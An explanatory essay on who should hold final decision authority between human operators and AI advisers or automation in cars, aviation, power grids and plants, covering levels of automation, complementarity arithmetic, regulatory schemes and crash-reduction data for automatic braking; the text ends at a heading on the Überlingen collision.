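# Who has the final say: dividing decisions between people and AI advisers in safety-relevant control systems

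## Advisers, controllers and the meaning of decision authority

Decision authority is the right to determine which action a system takes, including the right to overrule the other party. It matters wherever both a computer and a person could decide what to do, as in cars, cockpits, railway dispatching offices, power-grid control rooms and chemical plants. Usually the machine recommends and the person decides. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, air traffic, where everyone from the strategic flight planner to the controller at the screen bears ultimate responsibility for safety, while the industry adds more automated support to cope with growing traffic. Whether people should keep the final say as machines improve is disputed, partly because people use the terms loosely.

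### One control loop

A driver is heading into a city when the dashboard recommends leaving the motorway at the next exit. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) uses a version of this common example. The roads and the cars on them are the physical process. Cameras, phones and detectors in the road surface measure the cars' speed. An AI system uses these measurements to predict a jam and pick a route that avoids it. The driver reads the recommendation, perhaps remembers that the exit leads past a school at closing time, and either takes it or drives on. Her choice changes traffic slightly, the sensors detect the change, and the AI system uses the new measurements for its next recommendation.

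A plant operator is in the same kind of loop as a driver. When the temperature in a reactor climbs, the AI recommends cutting the feed by five per cent, the operator decides whether to do so, and the temperature responds. The main difference is how long each person has to decide. An operator may have ten minutes, enough to check the recommendation against other instruments or ring a colleague, whereas a driver may have only two seconds before an exit.

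Engineers call the machine part of such loops a cyber-physical system. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 for the combination of computing hardware with the automatic control of physical processes, according to *Building a Cognitive Twin Using a Distributed Cognitive System* (2025). The US standards institute NIST later defined these systems as "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) quotes that definition and adds that people remain indispensable to what the systems do. A cyber-physical-human system consists of a physical process, the computers that sense and steer it, and the people whose decisions affect it, treated as one system.

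The extra word changes how engineers need to design the system. *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (2021) criticizes the many designs that still treat the person as an external and unpredictable element. A routing system built that way would calculate traffic as if every driver took the exit it suggests, and so would predict traffic that never appears.

In both loops the AI is an adviser, which means it recommends an action but does not carry it out. When the driver stays on the motorway against the recommendation, she overrides it. Her adherence is how often she does what the AI recommends.

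### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In everyday speech, "the pilot is in charge" can mean that the pilot knows how to fly the aircraft, has the right to decide, is operating the controls, or will answer for a crash. These four meanings correspond to ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is the skill, information and time needed to make a good decision. Authority is the right to decide. Control is actual influence on events, which requires a working loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. Responsibility is the duty to see that the outcome is acceptable and to answer for it if it isn't.

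The person with final authority over a decision is not always the one best able to make it. An airline captain can take over from the co-pilot at any moment, even when the co-pilot is flying better. A driver half a second from a collision may have the authority to overrule the car's automatic braking, but she has no time to use it well. The designers of HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, let the automation take over in such emergencies. They knew the driver was then far less able to control the vehicle, but they let her take control back because regulations at the time required that a driver could always override.

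Control can lapse even when authority has not changed. Suppose a driver believes the car is steering, while the car's software has registered that she is. She still has authority over the car, but nobody is steering it. HAVEit dealt with this by keeping the automation in control until it detected a sign that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, pressure on a pedal or the press of a button. If no sign came in time, the vehicle brought itself to a safe stop. The opposite problem, in which driver and car both steer and pull against each other, annoys drivers but is easier to correct.

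Responsibility is separated from the other three when an automatic system runs a plant overnight but the operator on shift must still answer for what it does.

A sensible design rule follows from the distinctions. Nobody should answer for more than they have the right to decide, and nobody should have the right to decide more than they can decide well. As an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

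The rule is hard to keep because laws, manuals and software settings fix authority and responsibility in advance, while ability can change within a second, when a sensor fails or a driver nods off. Designers therefore also need to decide who has the right to transfer control. In normal driving, HAVEit gave this right to the driver, who could switch between levels of automation, while the car could only propose a switch.

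A person and a machine can divide control in two ways. In shared control, both act on the same control at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver is holding it. In traded control, full control passes back and forth between them, as with an ordinary autopilot.

### What people and machines do better

The oldest systematic attempt to divide the work looked only at ability. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control, written with nine colleagues, and one chapter contained 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce it in full. People came out ahead in six respects:

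- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing very large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines came out ahead in the other five:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
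- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, which included computation
- doing many different things at once

Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Most of the human column is now out of date. Machines took over bulk storage long ago and much pattern recognition after that, and an AI adviser that proposes how to relieve an overloaded power line is doing what Fitts's group would surely have called judgment. The group partly expected this, warning in its report that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

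Some objections to the list are more serious than its age. It has no place for tasks that people and computers both do well, or that neither does well, and it assigns each task permanently. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argued that giving a task to a computer changes the person's job, often in ways nobody planned, and so creates new weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou set out these criticisms at length but still defend the list as a good approximation of why automation happens, because machines tend to be given the tasks they do better than people.

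That is probably right as a description of what industry automates, though it doesn't address who has authority. A machine may compute a better route than any driver could, but that doesn't settle whether the driver may refuse it.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of authority came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that a person operates remotely through cameras and mechanical arms. Murky water and poor communication make continuous steering difficult, so it helps if the on-board computer can manage short stretches by itself while the person watches and steps in. Their report set out ten ways of dividing a decision between the person and the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated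 the scale in the form most people now cite, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept or reject it, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
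| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Veto in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Respond afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting | Respond to what it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The change from level 5 to level 6 matters most for decision authority. If the operator does nothing, the machine takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The operator can formally block the machine at both levels, but the veto at level 6 is useful only if there is enough time to use it. Thirty seconds may be plenty for a reactor that heats slowly, but too short for an operator who is dealing with another alarm.

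A person is "in the loop" when nothing happens until she acts or approves, which covers levels 1 to 5. She is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while she supervises and can step in. Level 6 is the clearest case, and level 7 also fits if she can still halt or reverse what the machine has started. Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" in a different sense, for a person who has stopped following the situation, whatever her formal rights. An operator who approves every recommendation without looking at the plant is therefore in the loop, because her approval is required, but also out of the loop in this second sense. Much of the confusion in policy documents comes from treating a person's approval as proof that she was paying attention.

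Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. One problem with the scale is that it has a single dimension, as though a machine had only one amount of automation.

### Four stages, and where an AI adviser sits

Parasuraman and colleagues split the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. In the chemical plant, the stages are reading the thermometers, predicting the temperature ten minutes ahead, choosing a five per cent cut and turning the valve.

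An AI adviser is highly automated at the first two stages, stands somewhere around levels 2 to 4 at the third, and is absent from the fourth. Compare it with an old-fashioned emergency cut-out that shuts the feed whenever the reactor passes a fixed temperature. The cut-out does almost no analysis, and it acts without asking anyone. So the far cleverer machine has far less authority. (In the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, automation means that a device independently accomplishes a function that a person used to carry out. The cut-out fits that definition easily. The adviser fits it for the analysis and not for the valve.)

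The stages also show that software can influence a decision without having authority over it. If the software filters 400 alarms down to the six it ranks highest, the operator still has the final say, but bases the decision on information the software selected.

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council panel recommended much the same mixture. It wanted reliable, high-level automation for gathering, combining and presenting information, along with aids for controllers' decisions, most urgently for keeping aircraft apart. For the last stage, the panel recognised only two settings, manual or automated.

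Advisers differ at the third stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It presents evidence for and against a range of possible measures, whereas a more ordinary tool would give one answer to accept or reject. This approach is closer to level 3 than to level 4 on the ten-level scale. It is meant to draw on the operators' expertise and discourage them from relying on the tool too much or too little.

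### Better than whom?

Arguments about authority usually rely on a claim that a person and an AI do better together. Whether that is true can depend on whether they are compared with the person alone or the AI alone. Suppose a plant operator faces 100 decisions. She gets 80 right on her own, and the AI gets 85 right on its own. When she sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, she gets 83 right.

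The operator has gained three decisions from the AI. That is augmentation: the person with AI does better than the person alone. But the plant would have gained two more by letting the AI decide everything. Complementarity requires the person with AI to do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone, and here it fails. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, meaning measured error:

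L(pair) < min { L(person), L(AI) }

When loss is the share of wrong decisions, the pair's loss is 0.17, the person's is 0.20 and the AI's is 0.15. There is no complementarity because the pair's loss is not below the AI's. "Synergy" is another term for complementarity in some papers.

An operator with an AI adviser can perform better than the operator alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 70, only the operator in 10, only the AI in 15, and neither in 5. Alone, the operator would be right in 80 cases and the AI in 85. The operator can't tell which kind of case she is facing. She keeps her own answer in 7 of the 10 cases where only she is right, but also in 9 of the 15 where only the AI is right. Compared with always following the AI, her overrides gain 7 correct decisions and lose 9, so the pair is right in 85 + 7 − 9 = 83 cases. With perfect judgment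 about when to override, the pair would have been right in 95.

Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge how little the measure covers. It is relative, so two very poor decision-makers can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together. Computing it requires knowing the right answers, so it describes past performance and can't help an operator decide whether to trust the recommendation on her screen. It also leaves out the time and effort the gain requires. Their setting is prediction, such as a clinician classifying skin lesions, and control adds further difficulties. A driver who takes the exit never finds out what staying on the motorway would have been like, and each action changes the situation for the next decision. Errors also differ in severity. If the pair's 17 mistakes are small inefficiencies and the AI's 15 include an explosion, the pair is the better arrangement despite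 its lower score.

### The rival answers

The traditional view, known as human-centred automation, is that the person must always have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, object that whether this is correct depends on the context. Their view would let the machine decide in defined situations, especially those that develop too fast for a person to respond. A more flexible proposal gives authority in each case to whichever party is more likely to get it right, for instance through deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Some engineers leave the decision with the person and design the advice for someone who may not follow it. Some critics think that a final say without real control mainly shifts blame onto the operator, and they want those who design and deploy the system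 to bear responsibility.

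## The case for leaving the final decision to a person

Human-centred automation developed in aviation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) set out a concept and guidelines for NASA, and the US design standard for aviation later drew on Billings's work. Under that standard, automated systems must keep the user in command. Following Billings, the FAA reasons that automation should be subservient because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

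An essay that appears to be by Billings, reposted online as *Issues concerning human centered* (2017), describes the aircraft that worried him. Some had ten modes for changing altitude, several of which interacted with other modes. After programming a flight from New York to Tokyo, the crew might have very little left to do. A programmer could take authority away from the pilots with a line or two of code, "yet the human always remains responsible for the outcomes".

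Billings argues that pilots' authority has to match the responsibility that comes with their job, so the case for giving them the final say doesn't depend on their being better than computers. This is the first half of the rule responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. The second half, that pilots must be able to use the authority they have, depends partly on designers, so the FAA also requires automation to alert the user when it fails or degrades, and to allow a manual override.

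The engineer Dirk Söffker defended a similar hierarchy in a published debate with the social philosopher Weber in 2006. According to *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025), he argued that machines should supply data and take over routine tasks, while a person keeps final authority, especially in ethically sensitive decisions. He also wanted clear rules for how people and machines interact, so that operators would not become complacent.

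People who want a person to make the final decision usually treat three different arguments as one. The arguments rest on different facts and don't all support the same way of dividing decisions between people and AI advisers.

### Only people can be held to account

If a reactor overheats because the operator ignored a warning, her colleagues can ask her why, a court can judge her reasons, and the company can retrain or dismiss her. Nobody can hold software to account in these ways. Söffker and Shyshova attribute the difference to freedom of decision. On the view they describe, only those who can choose consciously are responsible, so nobody is responsible for a decision that a machine makes by itself. The argument is most persuasive when a decision depends on values. A grid operator who must cut power to one of two districts is choosing who will suffer, and the residents can fairly expect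 a person to make that choice.

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding version. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed a theory of it, which Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, also apply to civilian systems. The theory sets two conditions for holding someone responsible for an action: the process that led to it must respond to reasons for and against it, and the process must be the person's own. An operator who cuts the feed on the AI's advice meets the first condition if she would have refused had she known that a sensor was broken, while an operator who approves everything does not. Liu and Xu also limit the AI's role according to risk. It may decide routine, low-risk matters alone, propose decisions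 under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a person who decides when the risk is high.

The argument shows that some person must answer for the outcome, but not that this person must be the operator or must decide at the moment of action. The engineers who chose an emergency cut-out's trip temperature can answer for its closures, even though nobody approves each one. Söffker and Shyshova similarly argue that people choose an AI's decision criteria, select its training data and tune it, so human influence is missing only from the last step.

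Accountability also has no effect on whether a decision is good. Söffker now acknowledges a conflict between accountability and decision quality, after an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic in which the AI alone made fewer errors than any arrangement involving a person. Anyone who still wants a person to decide in such a case has to accept some extra errors in order to have someone answer for them.

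### People notice what the machine was not built for

In the standard example, from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg rightly ignores the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for the injury (Wikipedia, *Paul Meehl*).

Broken-leg cases, where a person knows a relevant fact that the software doesn't, also occur in control rooms and on roads. For example, a driver may stay on the motorway because the recommended exit leads past a school at closing time. In air traffic control, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), one known way for the software to fail is that it may lack information the controller has.

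Meehl, however, meant the case as a warning to experts. He thought that facts as decisive as a broken leg were rare, and that clinicians should seldom depart from a sound formula. Evidence from outside control systems supports him. Bishop and Trout report in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* that simple statistical formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts with the same evidence, and usually more so. One such formula predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters did.

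The two findings are compatible because the experts in that comparison had the same evidence as the formula, while the observer in Meehl's story had more. An operator therefore has a good reason to override when she knows something that the system's inputs leave out and that clearly changes the outcome, but a much weaker one when she only weighs the same thermometer readings differently. She can ask herself which she is doing, though under pressure she may not answer honestly.

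Engineers can also update the software to account for known exceptions one by one. A routing system that includes school hours no longer needs the driver to remember them. That leaves unforeseen events, which software often handles badly because its training data contained nothing similar. People adapt better, as Söffker and Shyshova argue, but they are prone to fatigue and to inconsistency under time pressure, and the operator won't have been trained for an event that nobody foresaw. The argument is therefore sound, but it supports the person's authority mainly where she has separate information and enough time to use it.

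### A second decision-maker catches errors

Suppose an AI adviser gives bad advice in 2 cases out of 100, and the operator misses a fifth of it. Only 0.4 bad recommendations per 100 cases then get through, a fivefold reduction, even though the operator may be worse than the AI on her own. Of the three arguments, only this one could justify keeping a weaker decision-maker in charge of a stronger one.

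The calculation assumes that the operator's failures are mostly independent of the AI's. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, she will approve nearly all the resulting bad advice. Plants can reduce this risk by training staff to check AI output against other sources. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, recommends such training, with sources that include separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operators' own senses.

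A second decision-maker also adds errors, because she will sometimes reject good advice. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias.

The argument also doesn't settle whether the person or the machine should come last, because a machine that checks a person's decisions gives the same two chances to catch a mistake. Strictly, catching errors requires only the right to stop an action, not the right to choose one. Stopping may be enough in a plant with a safe shutdown, but it isn't in air traffic control, where, as Gaube and colleagues put it, "aircraft cannot be parked or paused". A controller who rejects the software's solution has to find another while the aircraft keep flying.

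### What regulators let the AI do

Regulators have turned this view into graded schemes. A concept paper from the European aviation regulator EASA, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024, classifies AI by how much authority the system has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 outlines "notional" levels of AI and autonomy. On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water works and traffic signals. The guidance separates AI that only recommends from AI that directly influences control.

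| Scheme | Who decides | Who may overrule | What the AI may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Level 1 | The user | The user, who carries out every action | Analyse information and support the decision |
| EASA Level 2 | The user, or the AI under the user's direction | The user, at any time | Select and carry out actions |
| EASA Level 3A | The AI | A person who monitors remotely | Decide and act |
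| EASA Level 3B | The AI | No end user | Decide and act |
| NRC Level 1 | A person | The same person | Offer guidance that would not affect plant safety or control |
| NRC Level 2 | A person, who vets and carries out the advice | The same person | Recommend actions that could affect safety or control |
| NRC Level 3 | The AI | A supervisor, though the definition spells out no right of override | Make decisions and run operations |
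| NRC Level 4 | The AI | Nobody | Operate and adapt by itself |
| CISA and partners, advisory AI | Operators and engineers | Operators and engineers | Recommend |
| CISA and partners, AI in control | The AI, within safety limits | Operators, at built-in intervention points | Adjust the control logic |

The same level number can mean different things in different industries. In aviation, the AI may act by itself at EASA's Level 2, whereas in nuclear power it may only recommend at the NRC's Level 2.

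EASA's scheme closely follows the accountability argument. The agency considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, because the user remains answerable. It expects Level 3 to need special treatment, since authority passes to the machine. It also decided to initially keep machine-learned components out of the most safety-critical categories of aviation systems, whatever their level of authority.

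EASA is still developing that scheme. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels, including a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August, covers Level 3 and operations where the user is remote or absent. EASA is more cautious in its formal rulemaking. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these specifications prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, the levels at which a person can still override the AI, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation.

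The NRC's levels are much less developed, and the commission presented them as a guide to how closely it might need to examine a system. In a footnote, it distinguishes automation from autonomy. Reactor protection systems already act automatically when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, which the NRC calls automation because engineers wrote the rule in advance. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that learn from data both when to act and what to do. This distinction complicates the case for human authority, because nuclear safety has never depended on a person approving every safety action, and the new element would be a machine acting on a rule that no engineer wrote.

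More recently, the commission has also addressed its own use of AI. The goals in NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, include raising staff productivity and training employees to use AI tools. Work on the industry's use of AI continues. Participants in a public workshop on 15 September 2026 discussed progress on regulatory and technical questions across the nuclear sector, according to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a page named after the term that US agencies now use for AI. Older guides also restrict AI. NEI Magazine reports that some of them imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation-safety tasks, although a digital adviser could keep track of the regulations and write reports.

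CISA and ASD's ACSC state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise plants to put an AI adviser's recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. They are warier of AI that acts on the controls, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise limiting such control unless a person is in the loop. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies also want operators to be able to switch off AI features in equipment they buy, and plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. This advice to plant owners has no legal force of its own.

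### An air traffic controller's choices

Gaube and colleagues, who are specialists, use a worked example from air traffic control to describe what having the final say involves. They did not test it on controllers. In the example, each controller handles one sector of airspace. The software forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of possible collisions and recommends routes that avoid them.

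Suppose an AI adviser warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft will pass too close and recommends turning one of them left. The controller compares the alert and the predicted paths with the radar picture and the flight strips, which record each aircraft's plan. She also watches for anything unusual, such as a weather alert or a report that the software is making errors. To judge the risk, she considers how reliable the system has been lately, how confident she is in her own view and how busy she is.

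The controller can accept the recommended turn, modify it (by making it smaller, for example), or reject it and use her own solution. If she is unsure and has time, she can check with the pilot, her supervisor or ground staff first. She oversees the AI by accepting or overriding its recommendations, not by inspecting it as a separate task. The control system logs everything she does, and developers can later study which recommendations controllers accepted and which they rejected.

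If the software seems dangerous, a controller can temporarily disable particular functions and go back to manual procedures. It is less clear who may switch off a whole system. Gaube and colleagues give both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, but elsewhere they leave decisions about activating and deactivating systems to supervisors. A control room would have to settle this in advance, especially because they list unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor, along with heavy workload, among the ways oversight can fail.

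The right to switch a system off is of little use unless people can manage without the system. Many air traffic organisations, for example, keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

### Three operating modes for grids, railways and air traffic

Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose three modes of operation for power grids, railways and air traffic. In "AI-assisted full human control", the AI only advises. In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs information about what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the AI carries out self-contained functions without help, but the operator still chooses and combines them to get a job done. If something fails, control has to fall back to a mode in which people can intervene in detail.

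GridOptions, which proposes ways to relieve overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead, uses only the first mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would explore the more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and able to explain its proposals.

That makes human authority provisional, to be relaxed as evidence builds up. EASA likewise says that its levels reflect the staged approach most of the industry is planning, from assistance through teamwork to greater autonomy. In Billings's view, however, the person must command because she is responsible, so a better record for the machine gives her no reason to step back. Much of the apparent agreement between regulators and engineers about human final authority obscures this difference over whether it is provisional, which will matter more as the machines improve.

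### Telling good advice from bad

Both versions require the person to tell good advice from bad, at least better than chance and sometimes much better, and no rule can confer that ability. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem. The relevant information has to reach the operator in time, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Then she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that will still work. EASA likewise warns aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

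Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the condition is. Let *a* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the operator corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that she replaces with something wrong. Her power to override improves on always following the AI only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

The plant operator whose AI was right in 85 cases out of 100 narrowly failed this test because she corrected 7 of its 15 errors but wrongly overrode 9 of its 85 right answers. If the AI improves until it is right in 98 cases, and she keeps correcting and overriding at the same rates, she gains about one correct decision and loses about ten. Her judgment is no worse, but she has fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject.

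Counting errors equally may undervalue her overrides, because the mistakes she prevents could be far worse than the ones she causes. With the better AI, her overrides would still do more good than harm if an uncorrected AI error did more than about 11 times the damage of a wrongly rejected recommendation. That ratio is plausible in a chemical plant, where rejecting good advice may only reduce output. It is less plausible in air traffic control, where a controller who rejects a good turn may leave unresolved a conflict between aircraft.

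## The case for letting the machine decide in defined situations

At 62 mph, a driver who needs a second and a half to hear a warning, look up and press the brake travels about 40 metres before the car starts to slow. If the car waits for her decision, a slow response has the same effect as a refusal. Inagaki and Sheridan would let the machine decide in situations like this, and they apply the same reasoning to a pilot who has only moments to decide whether to abandon a take-off.

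Suppose a car's sensors detect 100 apparent emergencies, of which 90 are real and 10 are false alarms. A driver who gets only a warning brakes in time in 30 of the real emergencies and sensibly ignores 9 of the false alarms. A car that brakes by itself prevents 60 more collisions but brakes unnecessarily 9 more times. Letting the car decide is better unless an unnecessary stop does nearly seven times as much harm as a collision. In general, automatic action beats advice if

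*g* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *g*) × *v* × *F*

Here *g* is the share of alarms that are genuine, *r* is the share of genuine alarms that the person acts on in time, and *v* is the share of false alarms she would reject. *H* is the harm from a missed emergency, and *F* is the harm from a false intervention.

Supporters of machine authority think *r* is low in emergencies and *F* is usually small. Engineers can check both claims, at least roughly, because some safety systems come in two versions, one that warns and one that acts. Few of these systems use what is now called AI, but they raise the same question about authority.

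### Warnings and brakes in cars

Forward collision warning tracks the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver if a crash is likely. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) was an early large comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund. It used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 to calculate how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead, per insured vehicle per year. The main comparison group was cars of the same models whose buyers had not paid for the optional system.

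Warning alone cut these crashes by 27 per cent, and warning with automatic braking cut them by 50 per cent. Out of every 100 crashes, 73 would remain with the warning and 50 with both, so adding automatic braking removed nearly a third of the crashes that remained with warning alone. This estimate is rough because the two groups of cars came partly from different makers. Cicchino also studied two Volvo models with a low-speed system that braked without warning the driver. The system worked only up to 19 mph, yet these cars had 43 per cent fewer such crashes than similar cars without it.

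However, other vehicles ran into the back of cars with both warning and automatic braking 20 per cent more often, presumably because the cars stopped more sharply than the drivers behind expected. With warning alone, such crashes fell by 13 per cent.

Later studies had far more data. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. They estimated that warnings alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 49 per cent. If these figures are right, warnings alone provided about a third of the benefit of the combined system.

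Aukema and colleagues had no reliable mileage figures, so they used a method known as quasi-induced exposure. They compared how often a car hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit it from behind, on the assumption that a car's front sensors don't affect the second kind of crash:

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) / (striking ÷ struck, without it)

If cars without the system strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times another vehicle strikes them, and cars with it strike only 51, the reduction is 49 per cent. This calculation relies on the assumption that automatic braking does not change how often a car is struck, and Cicchino's finding about rear impacts suggests that it does. If automatic braking really makes rear impacts 20 per cent more common, the 51 should be about 61, and the true reduction is nearer 39 per cent. But Cicchino's own estimate, which does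 not rely on this assumption, was also about half, so the large effect of automatic braking seems reliable.

The newest large US study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It covers 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1 per cent less often. The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8 per cent for fatal or serious ones. The systems have also improved, cutting rear-end crashes by 45.5 per cent in the oldest cars and 51.6 per cent in the newest.

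PARTS could not repeat the comparison between automatic braking and warning alone, because every car with automatic braking also had a warning and few newer cars had only the warning. It found a similar contrast for crashes in which cars run off the road. Lane-departure warnings did not significantly reduce these crashes, but adding a system that steers the car back into its lane reduced them by 5.3 per cent. The data record whether a car had a feature when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had switched it off.

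Heavy trucks are an exception. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 carriers, whose trucks travelled more than 2 billion miles between 2017 and 2019. Warning alone reduced their rear-end crashes by 44 per cent, and automatic braking reduced them by 41 per cent. The researchers had not expected this result, and suggested that the drivers, the way they drive or the particular systems might explain it.

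| Vehicles and crashes | Reduction with warning only | Reduction with automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2010–2014, hitting the vehicle ahead | 27% | 50% |
| The same, with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Cars, model years 2015–2020, hitting the vehicle ahead | 16% | 49% |
| The same, with injuries | 19% | 53% |
| Cars, model years 2015–2023, running off the road | Not significant | 5.3% |
| Heavy trucks, 2017–2019, hitting the vehicle ahead | 44% | 41% |

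If professional drivers do respond to warnings much more reliably, *r* depends on the people and their job, and automatic action has to be justified separately for each group.

### The US braking rule

US regulators have already chosen automatic action for cars. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a standard that requires both collision warning and automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The main carmakers' association called the standard disastrous and challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

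The original deadline was September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its preliminary tests had found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

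Carmakers already fit automatic brakes to nearly all new cars and light trucks, so the disagreement is over how well the brakes must perform. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes how 20 manufacturers have now met the voluntary pledge behind this widespread adoption. The pledge requires much less than the federal standard. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

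### How a collision-avoidance system advises pilots

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. An encounter between two equipped aircraft runs as follows:

1. Each TCAS unit exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and tracks their distance and height.
2. If another aircraft is getting too close, the unit issues a traffic advisory, announced as "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
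3. If the danger remains, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", usually at 1,500 feet per minute. The two units coordinate so that one aircraft goes up while the other goes down.
4. The pilots should respond within five seconds.
5. The unit can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory as the aircraft move, and it announces when the conflict is over.

TCAS gathers information, analyses it and chooses the action, and on most aircraft the pilot carries it out. According to Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed*, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more when pilots comply better.

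### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

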